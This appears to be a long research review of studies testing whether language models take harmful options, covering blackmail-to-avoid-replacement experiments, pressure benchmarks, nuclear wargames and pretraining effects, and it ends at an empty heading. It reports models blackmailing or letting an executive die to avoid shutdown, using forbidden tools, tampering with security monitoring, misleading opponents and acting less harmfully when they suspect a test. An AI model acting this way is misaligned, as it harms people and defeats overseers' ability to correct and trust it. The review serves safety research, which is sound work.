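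Designers also have to decide what counts as harm and to whom. The basic framework of Richens and colleagues has a single user, but a guard robot has to consider at least two people, one of whom may be liable to some harm. Someone has to decide how to combine their interests, and the theorems about λ don't determine this.

Finally, a formula can only rank the options it receives. The overseers in Overman and Bayati's method score the actions the agent proposes and can't suggest others. If an agent that has to free up space on a server proposes only deleting the files or doing nothing, no value of λ will make it archive them instead. A low λ leads it to delete the files, and a high λ leaves the server full.

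## Do language models take the harmless route when one is open?

How much harm an agent does depends partly on its other options. Researchers have tested language models in situations where only a harmful option would achieve the goal, where a harmless option existed but kept failing, and where a harmless option worked. The most alarming results come from the first situation, so they show what a model does when no less harmful option would work, not whether it would pass up one that would.

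### When only the harmful option will work

Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers a text version of its email scenario, in which Kyle Johnson, the executive with the secret affair, plans to replace the AI system. The emails implied that nobody could persuade Johnson, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were unreachable, and that anyone who took over his job would agree with him. So the model had little reason to expect that appealing to someone senior or getting Johnson fired would work. The model could still let the company replace it, which would harm nobody but would mean giving up its assigned goal of serving American interests.

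Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson in 96 out of 100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 15. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did until Anthropic made a small addition to the prompt, which raised its rate to 12 percent.

In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described its replacement as a better-performing system with the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed Johnson at least sometimes, but many did it much less often.

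A deliberately extreme version put Johnson's life at stake. He is stuck in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen could kill him, and an automatic alert is summoning the emergency services. The model can cancel the alert, but it has been told to do so only for false alarms and that cancelling may endanger people inside. If the model does nothing, help will come. Anthropic excluded models that cancelled the alert more than 1 percent of the time when they had no reason to let Johnson die, because those models had probably misunderstood the situation. This left ten models.

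| Model | Blackmail, with an assigned goal | Blackmail, without one | Cancelling the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | about 0% |

Killing someone is far worse than blackmailing him, so a model that gave harm a reasonable weight should have cancelled the alert much less often than it resorted to blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.5 did, but DeepSeek-R1 left Johnson to die more often than it blackmailed him. The comparison is rough because blackmail can backfire, whereas Johnson's death would certainly stop him from replacing the model.

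These scenarios mostly test proportionality. With less harmful options ruled out, blackmail was one of the few ways to prevent the replacement, so the models' mistake was to treat preventing it as worth the harm.

The models also didn't seem to treat hurting Johnson as a goal in itself. None of them blackmailed him in a control version where they could read about the affair but faced no replacement and no conflict with the company's plans. In terms of the guard robot example, they gave too little weight to avoiding harm, but they didn't favor causing it.

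### Contrived dilemmas and suspicious models

Anthropic kept rewriting the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often, so the percentages don't estimate how often an AI system in a real office would blackmail someone. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the results in June 2025. It hadn't tuned the prompts to other developers' models, though, and most of those models blackmailed Johnson too.

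The prompts also hint at the harmful act, because an inbox that contains both an affair and a shutdown notice suggests blackmail. The control version partly answers this objection, since the affair was in the inbox there too and no model used it. But the models still didn't have to think of blackmail on their own, so the experiment is better evidence of how they choose between options than of which options they would come up with unprompted.

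A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. In 500 runs, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. The model used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that tests could underestimate how badly models would behave in real use. But a model already inclined towards blackmail might be more likely to conclude that the situation is real, which could also explain the difference.

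A model with a low blackmail rate can still do harm in other ways. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no threat but told Johnson's wife about the affair in an email disguised as an automated alert. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told every employee about the affair.

All of these models are now more than a year old. In 2026 reruns of the blackmail and server-room scenarios, the newest Claude and GPT models almost never took the harmful action in either scenario, even when the prompt said that nobody would review their actions. Some recent models from other developers still took it most of the time in both. The low rates could come from better training, or the newer models may recognise a well-known test. At least one Claude model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario looked like a test.

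### Adding another route

The control version took away the model's reason to act and didn't offer it a more ethical way to act, so it doesn't test Anthropic's claim that models preferred ethical routes when they had them.

The organisation Wiser Human tested the claim more directly by rerunning Anthropic's blackmail scenario with ten models and adding measures that companies use to keep employees from misusing their access. These included an *escalation channel*, which let the model hand the problem to a person, and compliance bulletins like those that remind staff of company rules. The most effective measure cut the blackmail rate across all ten models from 38.7 percent to 0.85 percent without any retraining.

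An escalation channel gives the model another way to pursue its goal, like giving a stun device to a guard robot that had only a gun. It doesn't make blackmail any less likely to work. The fall in blackmail is what we would expect if models give some weight to avoiding harm but more to achieving their goals.

Forbidding the harmful act was less effective in Anthropic's experiments than offering an acceptable alternative was in Wiser Human's. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Johnson in 37 percent of runs when it was told not to jeopardise human safety or use personal affairs as leverage. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wiser Human's covers ten models and Anthropic's covers one. But the results suggest that designers should give a model something acceptable to do as well as a list of things it mustn't do.

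The experimenters supplied an escalation channel here, but in a real office a model might have to think of writing to someone on its own. Wiser Human also worries that over longer tasks a model could escalate selectively to discredit people who might later threaten its autonomy.

Some models readily hand over decisions when that is a listed option. In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) gave models and people 1,200 workplace dilemmas in which a company rule conflicted with a business goal. In one, a large customer will cancel its subscription unless the company builds a special feature that its policy forbids. Participants could follow the rule, break it or escalate the decision to a superior. Most versions added a pressure, such as a private instruction from an executive or the promise of a bonus.

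With no added pressure, people followed the rule 71.8 percent of the time, broke it 10.9 percent of the time and escalated about 17 percent of the time. The prospect of a bonus or promotion raised their rate of rule-breaking to 20.1 percent. Leading models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, broke the rule for personal gain in only 0.6 to 4 percent of cases. GPT-5 escalated 31.3 percent of cases without added pressure and between 54 and 72 percent under pressure.

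Among the other models, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4, which anyone can download, broke the rule in 68 to 76 percent of cases without any added pressure. GPT-4.1-mini instead escalated 79.8 percent of cases, so its supervisor would have to handle most of them.

Breaking a company rule doesn't necessarily harm anyone, and building a feature for a loyal customer may do some good. A bonus means little to a language model, so resisting one shows little. The escalation rates are more informative because they show that some models will pass a hard decision to a person without special encouragement.

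### When the safe option keeps failing

Often a safe option exists but the tool for it is broken. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,874 simulated tasks built around this problem. Each task gives the model two tools that would achieve the same result. The safe tool follows the rules, but the model may have to gather information before using it. The harmful tool needs no such preparation and relies on a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a computer system or copying the model. The instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do.

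Whenever the model uses the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message and is told that the error isn't its fault. It then receives up to twelve messages that put it under increasing pressure, for example by bringing the deadline closer or threatening to replace it. The task ends when the model uses the harmful tool or the messages run out. A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it used the harmful tool.

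| Model | No pressure messages | With pressure messages | With pressure and a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

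The safe tool fails even in runs without pressure messages, so these scores don't directly show what a model does when the safe tool works. They do set an upper limit on how often it would choose the harmful tool first. A model doesn't know the safe tool is broken until it tries it, and going straight to the harmful tool would have counted against it in the runs without pressure. OpenAI's o3 therefore started with the harmful tool in at most about 2 percent of tasks. The limit is 37 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 percent for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Those two may often have ignored the warning before they had any reason to think the safe tool was broken.

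The models apparently understood the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked them whether they could use the harmful tools, they answered "no" over 99 percent of the time.

Giving the harmful tool a more innocent name made a large difference to some models. In one task, a name that began with "force privilege escalation" became one that began with "enable direct log access", while the tool's function and the warning about it stayed the same. Across all the tasks, such changes raised o4-mini's score from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. The model had an accurate description of the damage but seems to have overlooked it and judged the tool largely by its label. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by only 5.3 points, because it used the harmful tools most of the time whatever they were called.

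The scores under pressure are harder to interpret. A model that refuses twelve times and then gives in counts as failing. If the model stops because it sees no safe way to finish, the simulation sends it the next, more urgent message. It can send messages too, but it gets only an acknowledgement, and nobody fixes the safe tool.

Some of the increase may therefore come from giving the models more chances to fail. Each task has 13 stages, including the first one without pressure. Suppose that GPT-4o had a 4.7 percent chance of using the harmful tool at every stage, whatever the messages contained. It would then use the tool in

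1 − 0.953¹³ ≈ 46.5 percent

of tasks, which is almost exactly its actual score of 46.1 percent. The calculation is crude, because it treats the stages as independent. But the same calculation gives only about 39 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 77.8 percent, so extra chances alone probably don't explain that model's behaviour.

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, describe how an agent can gradually reason its way into breaking a rule. Their travel-planning agent has to get someone to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. It searches for trains, learns that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and tries some alternatives. It then books a flight as an exception because the trip is urgent. When the agent faces the same deadlock but the prompt lacks the urgent language, it refuses and explains that no permitted route is available.

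Researchers put agents under similar pressure in several kinds of task. GPT-4o complied with 71.1 percent of the rules under low pressure and 54.5 percent under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 60.9 to 69 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro also broke more rules under pressure, but its success rate fell.

Asking GPT-4o to check its plans for violations didn't help, and its compliance under high pressure was slightly lower, at 52.9 percent. Jiang and Tang also tried shielding the system's planner from urgent messages and failing tools. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance under high pressure from 46.8 to 55.8 percent, but GPT-4o's by less than two points.

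In the Tokyo example, the ban on flights stands in for a safety rule, and booking a flight hardly injures anyone. Still, the agent tried the permitted options and abandoned the rule when they ran out. A more thorough search wouldn't have helped, because no permitted option met the deadline. The agent needed to treat failing the task as an acceptable outcome.

### When the harmless option works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, gave ten models 16 invented dilemmas in coding, healthcare, finance and cybersecurity, each with an acceptable way to finish the task. In each dilemma, the model had three acceptable tools and three harmful ones, and one tool of each type ended the task. They ran each model 400 times. The share of runs that ended harmfully ranged from 22 to 98 percent across the models, and was above 65 percent for eight of the ten.

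An acceptable tool was always available in these dilemmas, but it didn't necessarily serve the agent's aim as well as the harmful one. This may explain why the result seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that models prefer ethical routes. The dilemmas set ethical duties against the agent's own survival or its loyalty to a user, so acting ethically could mean accepting a shutdown or disappointing the user. The harmful actions included tampering with security monitoring and suppressing warnings to hide an error.

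Wang and colleagues also chose settings to bring out as much misbehaviour as possible. Gemini 3 Flash, the model with the highest rate of harmful endings, wrote the dilemmas and simulated the environment for every model. Repeating the test with dilemmas from another source would show whether the ranking changes.

Further tests changed one setting at a time, from a baseline harmful rate of 70.3 percent. Telling the agent that it would be responsible for the outcome lowered the rate to 57.6 percent, while making the user responsible raised it to 76.9 percent. When the environment responded to harmful actions with only minor warnings, the rate reached 98.7 percent. The agent's behavior resembles that of the guard robot that avoids killing only because someone might hold it to account.

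However, the rate also rose, to 88.2 percent, when the possible consequences were minor fines instead of deaths or major losses. An agent that gave no weight to harm would have no reason to be more careful when lives were at risk, unless it expected a worse punishment. So harm may have had some weight in the models' choices, but not enough to outweigh the goal in most runs.

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated market in which an agent invests in internet memes. In each round, the agent reads about an event, chooses one of several memes and picks an online community to post it in. It earns points when people like the post. Some of the memes are funny and harmless, while others contain slurs, mock disabled people or encourage violence. In one condition, the agent learns that it must reach a financial target to stay in the market.

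All ten models chose harmful memes more often under this threat, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 percent. Even without the threat, the models' rates ranged from 26 to 79 percent, although harmless memes were available.

In 70 percent of cases in the simulation, harmful memes had the highest basic reward if the agent posted them to a sympathetic community, but they had a 30 percent chance of removal. The agents didn't have these figures, but their instructions included a warning that moderators might remove harmful posts.

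Choosing harmful memes more often didn't reliably raise returns. Six of the ten models had lower returns under the threat than without it, and GPT-5.1's return fell by more than 80 percent. In tournaments between agents, the more ethical ones finished higher overall. Returns also depend on where an agent posts, so the choice of meme may not explain the whole difference. Still, some of the harm was probably unnecessary even for the agents' own success.

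The models could usually identify the harm. Outside the market, they classified 81 of 92 memes as harmful. Under pressure in the market, they acknowledged harm for only 49 of the same memes. They may still have detected the harm without mentioning it.

The threat to the agent itself wasn't the only cause, because three models also recommended harmful memes in a version where they advised a client and had no stake of their own. All three recommended such memes more often than they had chosen them for themselves, even though they mentioned harm more often on average. Sakib and colleagues think the models choose harmful memes because they expect edgy content to pay. Giving the agents accurate figures for what each type of meme earns could test this. If the agents then switched to harmless memes, it would mean they had been overlooking them.

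## Do models use the peaceful options in simulated wars?

In most of these tests, a model could cause harm with a single email or tool. A *wargame*, a simulated conflict played over several rounds, gives the model many more options and an opponent who responds to its choices.

Early results, from models now long out of date, were discouraging. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed.

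### A nuclear crisis with 30 options

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country has better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

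On each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the opponent's next move and announce what they intend to do. They then choose their actions at the same time, and these can differ from what they announced.

Payne describes 30 possible actions in words, without numbers to rank them. Eight are concessions, which range from symbolic gestures of restraint to complete surrender and include proposing a ceasefire. A ninth action, "Return to Start Line", sends all forces back to where they were before the crisis. Eleven more range from formal protests and sanctions to all-out conventional war. The other ten are nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres.

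The game also includes accidents. When a model chooses a nuclear action, there is a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game replaces it with one up to three steps more extreme. Only the model that made the choice learns that this was an accident.

The table shows how often each model reached each level. Tactical weapons are for striking military targets, while a strategic attack would destroy cities.

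| Level reached at least once in a game | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95 percent of games. This may slightly overstate how often anyone used a weapon, because Payne ranks a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike, and a model that only made the threat would also count. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident.

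No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne concludes that the models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose accommodation or withdrawal. The claim about withdrawal depends on how he classifies "Return to Start Line", which is a sort of withdrawal. The models chose it 45 times, in 6.9 percent of their actions.

### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. In these, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level only 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. The other twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. In these games, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level every time and won six out of eight.

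In one of these scenarios, the two countries compete for rare earth minerals, and whichever controls more territory after turn 15 gets the entire mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

Payne suspects that the model's usual restraint comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a kind of post-training that uses people's ratings of a model's outputs. He hypothesises that this training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalating, not a prohibition on it. GPT-5.2 showed some restraint even above that threshold. In the two games where it reached all-out nuclear war by accident, it had chosen a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other, specifying that the strikes should avoid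 population centres. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that training caused the restraint.

The deadline could have had this effect without weakening GPT-5.2's concern about harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear strike gives the losing side a 0.7 chance of winning, and that the side counts the harm as equal to half a victory. The strike then scores 0.2 (0.7 minus 0.5). If waiting leaves a 0.3 chance of recovering by other means, the side waits. On the last turn, waiting scores zero, so the side strikes, even though it gives harm the same weight as before. That weight would have to be very low, though, for a mining concession to justify a nuclear strike.

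The deadline may not be the whole explanation either. Payne used different scenarios for the two kinds of game, and some of those with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, he told the models that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, defeat meant the government would be overthrown and its leaders imprisoned or executed. He accepts that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

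### Overlooked or rejected?

The concessions were on the list every turn, so the models didn't have to come up with them. The models could still have passed them over because they misjudged what conceding would achieve.

Much of the reasoning Payne quotes is about why restraint would fail. In one game, Claude considered backing down but chose multiple nuclear strikes instead, writing that "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's summary of the study, quotes GPT-5.2 dismissing conventional options because they were unlikely to win back territory. The models seem more likely to have rejected the peaceful options than to have overlooked them. But in these passages they mostly dismiss backing down in general and don't discuss the ceasefire proposal, so we can't tell whether they considered each concession separately.

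Payne's prompts also gave the models good reason to expect concessions to fail. In Claude's scenario, Payne warned the established power that backing down would trigger "a cascade of challenges globally". In another scenario, allies would defect to the rival if a leader appeared weak. Payne suggests that the models may have treated any concession as disastrous for their reputation, which would be consistent with what the prompts told them.

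Payne also gave the leaders personalities. One is cautious but worried about looking weak, and the other is dramatic, unpredictable and willing to take risks. Gemini described its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool it used intentionally, but the phrase comes almost word for word from the description of the second leader. Surrendering would have been out of character. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently with the same descriptions, and that each behaved similarly whichever leader it played. This is good evidence that the descriptions didn't fully determine the models' behavior, but they could still have made concessions less likely for all three.

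The accidents are a clearer case of models turning down a peaceful option. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and Payne's prompts raised the possibility of telling the opponent what had happened. No model ever did, although an explanation might have prevented retaliation. After one accident, Gemini deliberately left the misunderstanding uncorrected. It wrote that its opponent now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains.

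### Could a peaceful option succeed?

In Payne's game, the side that acts more aggressively generally gains territory, and it gains more when the difference between the two actions is bigger. A lead of five points wins outright. Otherwise, whoever is ahead at the end wins. Deaths don't affect the result, and the two sides can't end the crisis by agreement. If both propose a ceasefire, the territory stays as it is and the game continues.

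A concession therefore loses more territory than "Return to Start Line" against the same opposing move. Neither involves an attack, so the concession serves the aim less well without clearly preventing any harm. By the usual definition, it isn't a less harmful alternative to returning to the start line, and a model inclined towards peace would have had little reason to choose it. The complete absence of concessions is thus less alarming than it sounds. The models' rare use of "Return to Start Line" is more worrying, although that option also loses territory to an opponent who attacks.

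But the rules didn't force players to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The losing side finished only about half a point behind.

In another game, Payne told Claude and Gemini that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. Claude doubted the intelligence and chose "Return to Start Line" as its first move, and Gemini de-escalated in response. Although restraint was working, Claude then gradually escalated in order to win the game, and it did win.

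A person playing a board game might do the same, since nobody really dies. No people played Payne's game, so we don't know whether they would have made more concessions. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study were less aggressive than the models, but they faced a different crisis and weren't playing for a five-point lead.

### Games without a menu

League and Dawson (2026), researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, got very different results when they let the models write their own moves. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describes three games between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute.

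In the first game, each side set its own agenda. There were nuclear demonstrations, but the two sides avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance slightly in its favour. The two sides again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed.

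League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' disposition. They ran each version only a few times and note that their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways.

| | Models write their own moves | Models choose from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| No assigned goal | Ways out (League and Dawson's first two games) | Not tested in either study |
| Pressure to prevail | Nuclear use (League and Dawson's third game) | Tactical level reached in 95% of games (Payne) |

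The left-hand column covers only a few runs, but models used nuclear weapons in the third game without a menu, so a menu isn't necessary for escalation. The change just before that game was to Red's goal. A menu could still make escalation more likely by listing nuclear strikes for a model that wouldn't have thought of them, but nobody has run the games for the top right-hand cell, which would test this.

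Payne's games don't fit perfectly in the bottom row. He says his code doesn't give the models an explicit objective, but his scenarios describe the terrible consequences of losing, and in the minerals scenario he told the models exactly how to win, so in practice they had a goal.

League and Dawson propose running all four combinations with one model and one scenario, which they think would take a few hundred games. They would use the same version of the model throughout so that an update couldn't change the results. The experiment would be worth running before anyone treats Payne's percentages as a measure of how aggressive the models are.

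### Does escalation come from the training text?

Another explanation, from Panda and Reddie (2026) in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, is that models are trained on too much writing about threatening nuclear war and too little about avoiding it. The classic books on nuclear strategy cover threats, commitment and resolve. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. Officials express more doubt in private, but few of those conversations end up in training data. Panda and Reddie encourage strategists to write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war.

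This could explain why models expect concessions to fail, but not why none of Payne's models chose concessions already on the list, unless the text also affected how the models judged those concessions. It also doesn't easily explain League and Dawson's first two games, where models found peaceful ways out even though they had presumably learned from similar text. The text may matter mainly once a model has a reason to win, by making threats seem like the way countries get what they want.

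Models can also repeat history instead of responding to the situation. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a Cold War leader may likewise repeat what it has read about the Cold War. But no leader in that war used nuclear weapons, so simple repetition can't explain Payne's results.

Panda and Reddie think that games played entirely by models reveal little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson agree, but think the models' behaviour is still worth studying because governments are increasingly likely to use AI to inform decisions in such crises.

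### Advice on nuclear policy

A model that advises a government might answer a single question about what to do, rather than play a long game against an opponent. The company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, built a test of this kind. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) contains 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Of these, 76 are about escalation and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

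In the escalation scenarios, the options range from taking no action to using nuclear weapons. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option, such as a nuclear threat or strike, about 23 percent of the time, and others 8 percent.

These figures look much lower than Payne's, but they are shares of single answers, while his are shares of whole games. An average game in his study had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had an independent 8 percent chance of being nuclear, the chance of at least one nuclear decision in a game would be

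1 − 0.92³¹ ≈ 92 percent.

The calculation is rough because decisions in a crisis aren't independent and the benchmark counts threats as well as strikes. Still, an adviser that seems restrained on a single question could recommend a nuclear option at some point in almost every long crisis.

Asking a question only once can also be misleading. When each escalation prompt was asked five times, models gave the same answer every time for an average of 43 percent of the prompts. The most consistent model did so for 72 percent and the least consistent for 25 percent.

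Scale AI found that adding sentences to increase the pressure for a nuclear strike had little effect. The rate of nuclear choices changed by no more than about 8 percentage points, and the change wasn't statistically significant for five of the eight models. A deadline had a much larger effect on GPT-5.2 in Payne's simulations, although the tests are too different to compare directly. This may be because Payne's deadlines changed what would happen if the model waited, whereas an extra sentence may only make the situation sound more urgent.

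The country receiving the advice mattered more. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea, but in 10 percent when advising the United States. They may have been predicting what North Korea would do instead of working out what it should do, or treating a weaker country as having fewer alternatives. Scale AI says the benchmark can't determine whether such differences reflect bias or real differences between the scenarios. Asking separately what each country would do and what it should do would help distinguish predictions from recommendations.

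## Does restraint in language models come from their data or from later training?

Payne suspected that post-training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But models may acquire some restraint earlier, during pretraining, when they learn to predict human writing. Most people dislike hurting others without a good reason, and a model trained on their writing might absorb that aversion. This is the *data hypothesis*. According to the *post-training hypothesis*, developers add the restraint later, and further training can remove it.

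A *base model* is one that has had only pretraining. If the data hypothesis is right, base models should tend to avoid needless harm, and changing the pretraining text should change how much harm a model does, even after post-training. If the post-training hypothesis is right, base models should show little restraint, and a model that loses the effects of its post-training should behave like a base model again.

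Restraint could also come from both. Human writing includes thrillers, threats and stories about murderous robots, so a model can learn how both ruthless and decent characters behave. Post-training might then mainly affect which of them the model imitates. Most of the evidence fits this explanation better than it fits data or later training alone.

### A base model in charge of a country

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, compared four models that had been through post-training with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that hadn't. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attacks. These are the results when no country had attacked another before the game began:

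| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.78 |

The base model used nuclear weapons more than 30 times as often as any other model tested, while the post-trained GPT-4 never used them. In one game, the base model's explanation for a nuclear attack ended "We have it! Let's use it."

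The escalation score adds up all of a country's actions, weighted from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than the base model, though the difference is within the margin of error. But GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions as the base model, and most of its score came from posturing and non-violent escalation. By a rough calculation from the published counts, violent and nuclear actions make up about four fifths of the base model's score and a sixth of GPT-3.5's.

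This result is weaker support for the post-training hypothesis than it seems, because GPT-4-Base had no training in following instructions either. A model that picked actions at random would choose each one about 4 percent of the time, so a model that barely understood its task would also launch nuclear strikes fairly often. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm.

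### Agents that learn only from points

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 134 text-based games with labels for actions that involve killing, deception and other wrongs. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on ten of the games. They scored violations on a scale where an agent that acts at random gets 100.

| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations | Killing |
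|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 | 162 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7% | 106 | 102 |
| Llama 2, a language model | 12.8% | 104 | 81 |
| Llama 2 with an ethical instruction | 12.4% | 97 | 77 |

The agent that learned only from points did far more harm than one that acted at random. Part of the reason may be that a better player survives longer and has more chances to do harm. But the agent with a penalty avoided about nine tenths of the extra violations and scored only 7 percent fewer points, so most of the extra harm had achieved very little. The penalty works much like the guard robot's harm weight.

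The agent trained to score points reads the games through a small language model that learned from human text. Its knowledge of human writing didn't restrain it, because its later training rewarded only points. This complicates the hypothesis that restraint comes from data, since text may teach a system what harm is without making the system avoid it.

Llama 2 killed less often than the random agent, which might reflect some restraint. But it also scored barely more points than the random agent, so this is weak evidence of how it would behave if it could play well enough to try to win.

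Mujtaba and colleagues also steered trained agents without retraining them. They used a second program to predict which actions were harmful, then mixed its preferences with the agent's:

chance of an action = (1 − α) × agent's preference + α × second program's preference.

At α = 0.5, violations by the agent trained for points fell from 162 to about 100, but its score fell from 29.7 to 15.6 percent. This is a much worse trade-off than including a penalty in training. When Mujtaba and colleagues used the same method to steer the penalised agent towards harm, its rates of killing and deception rose almost to those of the agent trained without a penalty.

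### Changing what a model reads

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the data hypothesis directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four versions of a small language model and varied only the text about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from similar text with most of the discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

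Each model then answered thousands of two-option questions. The worse option would typically help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown. The table shows how often each base model chose the worse option.

| Pretraining text | Questions that the synthetic documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
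| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on plenty of text about people but little about AI did clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, which is some evidence that models learn restraint from ordinary human writing. Adding the usual discussion of AI to the training text made the model do worse. Panda and Reddie suggest that models escalate because they are trained on too much text about nuclear threats. That explanation relies on a similar effect, but nobody has tested it by changing the text about war in the training data.

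The 9 percent figure is weaker evidence than the 6 percent, because Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 training documents about well-behaved AI for each question in the first set and none for the second. The 6 percent is still imperfect evidence, since the same language model wrote both sets of questions. Language models also wrote the documents, and one of them, GPT-5 Mini, had been through post-training. Some of the restraint attributed to data may therefore have come from another model's post-training.

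The effect lasted after all four versions received identical post-training and then an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version with extra documents about well-behaved AI chose the worse option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the version with ordinary text. Oddly, the version with documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

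The experiment is the cleanest evidence that data matters, because the four models differed in little besides their data. But the models were small, each had only one training run, and answering a question with two options is much easier than showing restraint during a long task. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use to teach models to complete tasks.

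### Training that undoes restraint

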